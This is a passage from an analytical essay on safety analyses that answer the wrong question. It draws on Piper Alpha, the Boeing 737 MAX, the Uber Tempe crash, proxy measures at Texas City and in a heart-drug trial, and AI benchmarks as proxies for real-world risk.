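The paper's most striking claim is that engineers have under-predicted risk by a factor of 100 or more. It says they under-predict the likelihood of failure by a factor of at least 10 and the consequences by at least another 10. Multiplying the two factors is valid if both apply to the same failures, but the paper gives no table of predicted and observed failures that would let a reader check either factor.

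The paper's evidence comes mostly from investigations in which its authors took part, including those into the Piper Alpha oil platform, the *Exxon Valdez* tanker, the space shuttle *Columbia*, BP's Texas City refinery and the New Orleans flood defences. All of these were disasters, and looking only at disasters makes even good predictions look bad. Suppose each of 1,000 platforms has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year, and every operator has estimated this correctly. On average, one platform burns down each year. Its investigators find an assessment that put the chance at one in 1,000, which looks far too optimistic. A fair test would compare predictions with outcomes for every platform, including those that did not burn down.

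The paper also says that 80% or more of the causes of these failures were human, organisational or institutional. Even if this is correct, it doesn't imply a factor of 10. A model that leaves out the causes of 80% of failures, but is right about the rest, predicts a fifth of the failures, which is too low by a factor of five. To be wrong by a factor of 10, it would have to leave out the causes of 90% of them.

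The share of failures attributed to people and organisations can also rise without either getting worse. If an industry has 80 technical failures and 20 human ones a year, and engineers eliminate 75 of the technical failures, 80% of the remaining 25 are human. Investigators also have a lot of freedom in how they count causes. "The valve was missing, the permit did not mention it, and nobody had audited the permits" contains one technical cause and two organisational ones. Asking why nobody had audited the permits would add a third organisational cause.

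Bea and Mitroff may still be right about the direction of the error. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident*, a study from Stanford University, used risk analysis to work backwards from the disaster to the decisions that influenced it, and found that most of the errors were rooted in the organisation. A related Stanford paper, *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms*, extended probabilistic risk analysis in the same way, so that it could consider a change in maintenance procedures alongside the usual technical remedies, such as redundant equipment. Ordinary risk analysis can therefore cover organisational causes if someone decides to include them.

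### Piper Alpha and New Orleans

Explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people on the night of 6 July 1988. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, summarise the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that was mostly propane. Pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not yet started. Under a separate permit, other workers had removed its pressure relief valve and almost certainly covered the opening with a metal plate, which nobody had tested for leaks. When pump B stopped at about 21:45, the operators could reasonably have considered restarting pump A, since they knew of nothing seriously wrong with it.

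The operators would not have known about the valve because it was on the floor above the pump, some 15 metres away, and the suspended permits were in the safety office, filed by trade instead of by location. Each permit could have been accurate about its own job, but no document described the pump and its valve together. The inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kg of condensate probably escaped around the plate before igniting.

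The platform's design was a clearer Type III error. Occidental, the operator, had built Piper Alpha to produce oil and later added gas-processing equipment next to the control room and below the living quarters. The original safety design treated fire as the worst case. According to Macleod and Richardson, the company did not effectively revisit that assumption when the gas equipment brought a risk of explosion. The National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) reports a similar criticism from a speaker, who said the change was made on the assumption that the existing firewall would still provide the necessary protection. An engineer could have correctly shown that the wall would hold back a fire, but the platform now needed protection from a blast.

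The fire pumps are another example. Their intakes could suck in a diver, so the crew switched them from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, which was most of the time. This protected the divers but left everyone else without automatic fire protection. On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching the pumps to start them. Other platforms used a manual override only when divers were working close to the intakes. But a wider analysis of the pumps might not have been enough, because the inquiry also found that scale would have blocked many of the spray nozzles (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

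The inquiry's findings support the general argument of Bea, Mitroff and colleagues but conflict with some of their details. They write that engineers had studied the platform intensely before the accident and made engineering fixes that proved totally ineffective. Lord Cullen, as quoted in The Chemical Engineer, said instead that management had not systematically identified and assessed the potential hazards, and had relied on "merely a qualitative opinion". These statements could both be true, since a company can study a platform's steelwork closely without assessing what might explode. But if Cullen is right, much of the failure was a lack of analysis. Not everyone's view was too narrow, either. A member of the company's loss prevention department had warned in 1987 of a hazard like the one that destroyed the platform, but management did not accept that it would happen.

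The two accounts also differ about the neighbouring platforms. *A New Approach to Risk* says these platforms increased production after the first explosions because pressure in the pipelines had dropped. Macleod and Richardson describe only a late shutdown. The explosions had cut off communications, and the Tartan and Claymore platforms kept pumping oil until about 22:40 and 23:00. A shutdown valve on Piper Alpha had apparently failed to close tightly, so some of their oil flowed back onto the burning platform and fed a fire beneath the gas pipelines, which then ruptured. Stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped. On either account, an assessment that covered only Piper Alpha would have missed this source of fuel.

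The failure of New Orleans's flood defences during Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is an equally mixed case. Bea and Mitroff's paper attributes the disaster to a failure to treat flood control as a complex system. A task force set up by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed and built many of the defences, came to a similar view and called them "a system in name only". It found about 50 major breaches, nearly all caused by water flowing over the top and eroding the soil. But the wall along the 17th Street Canal gave way before the water reached its top. The designers had not allowed for a gap opening between the wall and the soil and filling with water, a mistake that a better analysis of the wall alone could have caught.

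### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A boundary that includes people can still be too tight if the analyst assumes they will behave in a fixed way. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, if just one of the aircraft's two sensors reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but it would act again after five seconds if the reading stayed high.

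In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157. One sensor read about 20° higher than the other on the first flight and about 59° higher on the second. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing classified this hazard in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". "Major" meant that the event was unlikely and might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*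 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) notes that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in civil aircraft. A "catastrophic" classification should therefore have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

Boeing chose "major" because it assumed, based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counteract it with normal control movements, immediately trim away the extra force, and follow memorised procedures.

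Boeing tested its classification with pilots in a flight simulator. The simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor because, it told the NTSB, it was studying the response to unintended activation regardless of the cause. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the pilot assessments and kept the classification.

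Boeing tested whether pilots could recover if the stabilizer moved by itself, but the safety of the design depended on whether they could recover if a sensor failed. Even a perfect answer to Boeing's question would have left the aircraft relying on one sensor, so this was a Type III error. Each crash also combined a faulty sensor with a crew that did not respond as Boeing had assumed, which is the kind of joint failure that Bea and Mitroff's formula counts twice.

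The response Boeing assumed was possible. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. After the stabilizer made several unintended movements, the captain cut off power to its motor, and the crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently also cut off the power, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the power seems to have been back on before the final dive. The NTSB based its report on preliminary information and, according to its announcement, did not analyse the pilots' actions. We therefore can't estimate from this evidence how often a typical crew would have succeeded, but it does show that Boeing could not treat success as certain.

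Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond in time. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing could also have simulated a faulty sensor using existing methods. Estimating how often crews would fail was harder, and a 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found no method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. But Boeing did not need an exact probability to see that its classification depended on the pilots, and FAA rules already required alerts to be understandable when several occurred together.

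### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A learned perception system was driving the car as part of Uber's automated-driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's report on the crash, published in 2019, reconstructed what the software did:

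| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before any emergency action |
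| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber's car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its radar had detected her early enough for it to stop. She was roughly 110 metres away at the time, and a car braking hard from about 44 mph, the speed it was travelling, can stop in about 30 metres. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

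The software could have slowed the car when its classification was uncertain. The National Academies recommend this in an example that closely resembles Tempe. If a vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle should slow down as it approaches, which may give the system a chance to recognise the object. Such a car would not need a perfect classifier, because the rest of the system would allow for classification errors.

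Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, either the software was supposed to confirm the danger or the operator was supposed to take over. But the operator had been watching a television show on her phone, and the car did not alert her until the delay was over. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

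Complacency makes the operator's reliability depend on the software's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert operator catches 99% of them, so one mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times better, but the operator relaxes and catches only 90%, one mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles. An analyst who tested only the software would report a tenfold improvement even though people on the road would be no safer.

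But a better component might have saved Herzberg. In a simulation after the crash, Uber's updated software recognised her as a pedestrian and began braking about four seconds before the time of impact. So the Tempe crash involved both a Type III error, about how well the operator would protect the public, and ordinary mistakes in the software. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17 and greatly reduced the impact speed in the other three.

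A more recent case from automated driving is less clear. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because it could make them drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such violations that school year, and said some happened after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo replied that its cars had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did. That doesn't answer the school district's question, which was whether children could rely on the cars to stop. But stopping for a school bus is a familiar legal requirement. Failing to do so looks more like an ordinary error than a boundary drawn too tightly, so the case is weak evidence that the pattern seen in Tempe persists.

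### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical systems, think AI developers often draw the system boundary around the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that as AI does more of the work in a system, people tend to shift from asking about "safe use of AI" to asking about "safe AI". They think this is backwards, because harm occurs in the world around the model. The same language model might be harmless in a tool for brainstorming slogans and dangerous in one that adjusts drug doses. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately from its function in a particular aircraft.

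Their alternative is to treat a learned model as an untrusted part and put a guard around it. A guard is a separate mechanism that checks what the model does while the system runs and intervenes if necessary. It can be much simpler than what it guards. For example, operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling everything that happens in the core. The Volvo's emergency braking could have acted as a guard for Uber's software.

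Bloomfield and Rushby also describe where such thinking belongs in the development of a critical system. Engineers describe the environment and what the system should do in it, look for hazards, then write safety requirements and check that they deal with every hazard. They specify and build the system only after that, and verify that it meets the requirements. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't do much of the early work because it doesn't know where its customers will use the model, so the customers have to do it. Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national safety frameworks for advanced AI and found that the frameworks relied on weak forms of assurance, such as asking testers to provoke bad behaviour, and on adjustments to the model itself.

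They go further and call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. They also consider superintelligent AI a remote threat and want policymakers to focus on nearer ones. The argument about boundaries doesn't depend on either opinion, because even a well-aligned model can cause harm if someone connects it to the wrong equipment or assumes that a tired operator will catch its mistakes.

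The same authors provide the strongest evidence for working on components. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether the software meets its requirements. All the failures came from the requirements themselves, as with MCAS. Verification consists mostly of code review, analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but which the industry knows how to do. Verification failures may be absent from the accident record because companies spend so much on preventing them. If companies stopped in order to concentrate on requirements, software faults might begin to cause crashes. Developers of learned models have no comparable record, so they can't yet assume that their verification is adequate.

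Guards don't remove the need for it either, because a guard is also a component. A guard that has to notice pedestrians will probably need a learned model of its own, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. The National Academies describe a similar difficulty with a guard that switches off automated driving in fog. If it uses a learned model to recognise fog, it will sometimes be wrong, and the car will drive in conditions its designers meant to exclude.

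Suppose a driving model and its guard each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. But if the two models learned from similar images, the guard might miss half of the pedestrians that the driving model misses, so both would miss one pedestrian in 200. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, someone has to test both models on the same difficult images and count the mistakes they share.

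Widening the boundary also makes the analysis harder, because each added person, procedure or neighbouring plant requires another estimate, often with little data behind it. Bea and Mitroff want analysts to consider everything from physical parts to laws and economic forces, but they don't say where to stop. Hazard-analysis methods that start from the whole system make the search more orderly, though someone still has to choose what the system is. A reasonable rule is to include a factor if it could plausibly change the decision. By that rule, the pilots' response to a failed sensor clearly belongs in the analysis, since Boeing's classification depended on it. The rule is much harder to apply for a company that sells a general-purpose model, because customers it has never met make many of the decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about such a model would be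 most useful to the people who build systems with it, and answering that would take careful work on the model itself.

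## A convenient measure in place of the harm itself

An analyst can put everything relevant inside the system boundary and still count the wrong thing. Safety work is mostly about harm that is rare, appears only after years, or leaves no usable record. Analysts therefore often count something easier to measure, such as minor injuries instead of explosions. This substitute is called a proxy, and even a correct analysis of it can be a Type III error.

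### How a proxy reorders the cases

Suppose a company wants to prevent deaths at its three equal-sized sites but can afford a thorough safety inspection at only one. Deaths are rare, so it ranks the sites by recorded injuries. In these invented figures, one injury in 1,000 is fatal and an explosion kills 20 people.

| | Injuries a year | Deaths a year from ordinary accidents | Chance of an explosion in a year | Expected deaths a year, all causes |
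|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing plant | 40 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Machine shop | 20 | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.022 |
| Refinery | 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 200 | 0.110 |

Based on injuries, the company would inspect the packing plant, although the refinery is nearly three times as deadly. Injuries put the packing plant and the machine shop in the right order, but they fail as a measure at the refinery because an explosion can kill 20 people without hurting anyone beforehand.

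Counting deaths would not have helped much. The refinery has a 95% chance of going ten years without an explosion. Most likely, nobody would die at any site in that time, and if somebody did, it would most likely be at the packing plant.

To put this in symbols, let $x$ be what the analyst knows about a case, $M$ the proxy and $H$ the harm. With enough data, a model that minimises squared error on records of $M$ approaches

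$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid x],$$

the average value of the proxy in such cases. The decision needs $h(x) = \mathbb{E}[H \mid x]$. If the decision is only which cases to deal with first, the difference between $m$ and $h$ does no damage as long as

$$m(x_1) > m(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; h(x_1) > h(x_2)$$

for every pair of cases. The packing plant and the refinery break this condition.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, pointed out that a training loss measures the distance between predictions and records, not lost life or health, so training can't reveal the problem. (A record can also mislead because treatment has already changed the outcome, but that problem needs a different remedy.)

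If the company tries to *reduce* the proxy instead of just ranking sites by it, it also needs whatever lowers $M$ to lower $H$. Better gloves might halve the injuries at the refinery, but the chance of an explosion would stay at 1 in 200.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without draining any. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum beneath the stack.

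The oil industry distinguishes personal safety, which covers falls and similar accidents to individual workers, from process safety, which covers fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP mainly measured and rewarded personal safety. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. But losses of containment (escapes of material from pipes and vessels) had risen from 399 a year to 607 between 2002 and 2004. The share of process-safety tasks that the refinery completed had fallen from 95% to 79%.

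The injury rate influenced at least one decision. A BP vice-president responsible for safety in refining told the investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but had not done so because injury rates had improved. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's business plan included a warning that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

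The federal workplace safety regulator used the same proxy, concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this left less attention for rare catastrophes. In a statement quoted by CBS News, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former U.S. secretary of state, said BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety at its American refineries.

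The tower's instruments failed in a different way. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the control screen showed about 2.4 metres of liquid when the actual level was about 48 metres. That was a wrong answer to the right question, and a working instrument would have corrected it. The executives' reliance on the injury count was a Type III error, because even a perfect count would have given them a reason to stay away. The count may also have been inaccurate, since, according to the business plan, the site was not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences.

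This error may explain only part of the disaster, because executives who wanted to save money might have ignored a better measure too. The executives already had other information. Consultants had surveyed the staff a few months earlier and found exceptional fear of a catastrophe, and the refinery's managers had presented the main findings to two senior executives in February 2005. BP's refining leadership was also demanding a 25% budget cut, and the refinery got less than half of that money restored.

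One refinery can't show how injury rates and explosions are related in general either. The safety board cites Trevor Kletz, a specialist in process safety, who observed that many companies with serious accidents had very low injury rates. But Kletz, like Bea and Mitroff, looked only at accidents, and low rates may be just as common at refineries that never explode. If so, a low injury rate would not be evidence that an explosion is either less or more likely.

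### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Nobody can rerun Texas City with a better measure to see how many people would survive, but medical researchers can sometimes make a similar comparison by treating half of a group of patients and comparing deaths between the two halves.

People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular beats, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives. A doctor could see within days whether a drug suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

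The trial's design makes it unusually informative about proxies. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators recruited heart-attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to find one that suppressed the extra beats. This worked in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only these went on to the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned each patient to the drug that had worked or to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

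So before the comparison began, the investigators had established that the drugs worked on the proxy in every patient. They stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989 because too many patients on those drugs were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
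|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients given the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those given the placebo. The difference of 4.8 percentage points, or one additional death for every 21 patients treated, is the misframing part of the loss in the earlier formula. A perfect answer to "Which drug suppresses this patient's extra beats?" led to prescribing a drug when it was better to give none.

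The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. A rough 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points, and trials that stop early because of a large difference tend to overestimate it. The comparison also excluded patients whose beats the drugs failed to suppress, so it does not show how the drugs affected them.

A doctor could hardly have discovered the harm from her own experience. Among 20 patients followed for ten months, she would expect one or two deaths with the drugs and about one without them. Fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so watching for these milder problems would not have warned her either, though each would have seemed a sensible measure of safety.

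What went wrong in the reasoning? The extra beats really did predict death, and the drugs really did suppress them. But a drug can affect the heart in more than one way, and the number of deaths depends on all of its effects together:

$$\Delta H = \Delta H_{\text{through the beats}} + \Delta H_{\text{by other routes}}.$$

The trial measured only the drugs' overall effect, so suppressing the beats might have done some good that a larger harm outweighed, or no good at all. The investigators did not know how the drugs had caused the additional deaths. They continued to test moricizine, but stopped that part early too, in August 1991, also because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registration.

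### Choosing what a model should predict

Developers of learned models choose a proxy whenever they choose a target variable. The best-known bad choice comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial model that hospitals used to select patients for a programme of extra care, meant for people with the greatest health needs. Databases have no variable for need, so the developer had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs.

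The model predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed no problem. But the Black patients with that score were considerably sicker, because the American health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white one. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients whose scores automatically qualified them for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

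They also trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. Predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. They then worked with the developer to try a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The new target was closer to need than cost alone, but it was still a proxy, since a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses.

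*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses the case as an example when introducing a study of how data scientists arrive at a target. The researchers interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it was good enough, instead of following the textbook order of deciding what to measure and then collecting data on it.

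They also treated some standards as more negotiable than others. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive accuracy. One would continue with a project only if the model's AUC was at least 0.7, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than one without it at least 70% of the time. None seems to have had a comparable minimum for validity, or whether the target measured the right thing. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because validity, unlike accuracy, can't be expressed as a single number.

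A data scientist may replace a relevant target with an easier one. A participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and changed to kidney function. Kidney function was easier to predict partly because the model's inputs included blood measurements closely related to the new target's definition. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and he said he would have worried more about this in a clinic.

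A hypothetical example shows how such a swap can make things worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need help, and the programme has room for 100. A model trained on need finds only 30 of them. A model trained on cost is much better at its own task and finds 80 of the 100 costliest patients. But if only 25 of those 100 costliest patients need help, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to need, its selection will include about 22 patients who need help. That is fewer than the 30 found by the model trained on need, which an accuracy threshold would have rejected.

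The choice of measure for judging a model can have a similar effect. A participant building an automatic essay marker judged models by their agreement with human markers, using the most prominent measure in the literature. The most accurate model by that measure almost never gave the top mark, so some students rewrote the same essay 30 to 60 times trying to get it. The participant then chose a different measure.

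The interviews can't establish how common any of this is, because the fifteen participants came from the researchers' professional networks and were describing their own work. The interviews do show that a misframed question need not come from carelessness. The participants generally knew that their targets were imperfect, and some had good reasons to accept them. One decided against testing schoolchildren more often to get a better target, because the tests would have taken time away from lessons.

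### A test score as a measure of danger

A language model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions, is also usually a proxy for a capability. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report such scores as if they were the capability itself. This matters for safety when the score is used as evidence about what people could do with the model.

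Biology is the clearest case. By 2025 the best models outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Governments and AI companies worried that such models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The tests measure how well a model answers experts' questions, but the risk depends on how many more novices could do the laboratory work if they had the model.

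Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the second question in a randomised trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on harmless versions of the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The investigators assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The investigators chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

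Five participants in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the result is consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial's evidence against the benchmarks falls short of proof. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs imply that the models would slightly more than double the rate, and a doubling lies inside the trial's interval. The trial does contradict the expected level of success, because four completions out of 77 in the model group are hard to reconcile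 with a true rate of 27%, let alone 40%. But the internet group also did worse than expected, so the forecasters may simply have underestimated the difficulty of laboratory work.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the investigators added a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated an improvement by a factor of 1.42 on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

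The participants' records suggest why a model with a high benchmark score might not help novices much. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can recognise a wrong answer, while novices often don't know what to ask. In one of the tasks the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and participants with the models requested the right materials no more often than those without. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, though this comparison was not randomised.

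The trial provides little evidence about newer models. Most of its models dated from the first half of 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since later models, better tools built around them, and more practised users could all change it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so completing its tasks is still a proxy for the ability to cause harm, although a much closer one than a test score.

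Other benchmarks have similar problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

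One of the review's examples is a benchmark that borrows questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a language model handles harder numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a more direct check, comparing how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. Rankings on safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. Rankings on one version of BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A model might therefore improve its BBQ score by reasoning better, without becoming less biased elsewhere. Desai and colleagues add that this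 is often the only bias test companies report when they release a commercial model.

Weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad. "Bias" could cover several different faults, each with a valid test, and Desai and colleagues had to use their own judgment to group the benchmarks. Even if every biology benchmark ranked the models identically, we would still need to test novices in a laboratory to find out how much the models help.

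### When a proxy is good enough

Using proxies is often better than refusing to use them. Suppose a company wanted to be 95% confident, from its record of explosions alone, that each of its refineries had less than a one-in-200 chance of exploding in a year. It would need about 600 refinery-years without an explosion. If it had five refineries, that would take 120 years, and it would have rebuilt all of them in that time.

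The U.S. Chemical Safety Board responded to the misuse of injury rates at Texas City by recommending better proxies. What it calls leading indicators show whether people are doing the work that prevents accidents, such as inspecting equipment on time. Lagging indicators count near misses and other things that have already gone wrong. Texas City's computer records contained a very good lagging indicator that nobody had reported. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level instrument.

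That measure would have been better than the injury rate because it covers a step that had to come before the accident. A tower can't overflow without first becoming too full, and a refinery's fuel can't burn in the open air without first escaping. When a measure covers a necessary step, a low reading is at least some reassurance and a high one is a reason to look closer. A low injury rate offers no such reassurance, because a refinery can explode without any earlier injuries. The extra heartbeats were not a necessary step either, since patients died after the drugs had suppressed those beats.

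By the same reasoning, a model with no knowledge of biology can't give a novice much help with it, so a very low benchmark score is more informative than a high one. But a model could fail a test of expert virology and still explain a routine procedure well. The models in the trial seemed to help most with growing cells, for which participants got plain step-by-step instructions.

A good proxy can also stop working once people are rewarded for it. In 2003, BP's managers removed the completion of process-safety tasks from the bonus formula, and the completion rate then fell. The reward may have kept people doing useful work or only ticking boxes, which the investigators found to be common at the refinery. The completion rate alone can't show which it was, so somebody has to inspect a few of the tasks marked complete.

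A similar check is possible for many learned models. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who worked on an online learning platform and had reliable reading-test scores from only a few schools. He trained a model to estimate reading ability from pupils' performance in an early lesson, checked its estimates against the test scores, and then used it for the other pupils. The interviewers call this bridging. It works only if the pupils with test scores resemble those without. He accepted some error because the results would inform changes to lessons rather than decisions about individual pupils.

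Even a close match between proxy and harm isn't enough to judge a treatment, because the treatment may cause harm by another route. Judging it requires a trial that counts the harm itself. For a model that only ranks people, a comparison within existing records may be enough, and it can be cheap. Obermeyer and his colleagues found the gap between cost and illness using data the hospital already had.

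## The right question asked about the wrong cases

A company can count exactly the harm it wants to prevent and still count it in the wrong place. Suppose an operator of self-driving trucks tests them on its usual routes, records every crash, and then has to decide whether to use them on a mountain route. These figures are invented:

| Road | Crashes per million miles | Share of miles in the test | Share of miles on the mountain route |
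|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Wet | 4 | 9% | 20% |
| Snowy | 40 | 1% | 20% |

In the test, the trucks crash about 1.7 times per million miles, compared with 2 for the company's human drivers. On the mountain route, human drivers crash 5 times per million miles, but the trucks would crash 9.4 times. The figure of 1.7 is correct only for the usual routes, so the company makes a Type III error if it expands because of the test result.

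If $r_j$ is the crash rate in condition $j$, and $w_j$ is the share of miles that the trucks will drive in that condition, the company needs to know

$$\sum_j w_j r_j.$$

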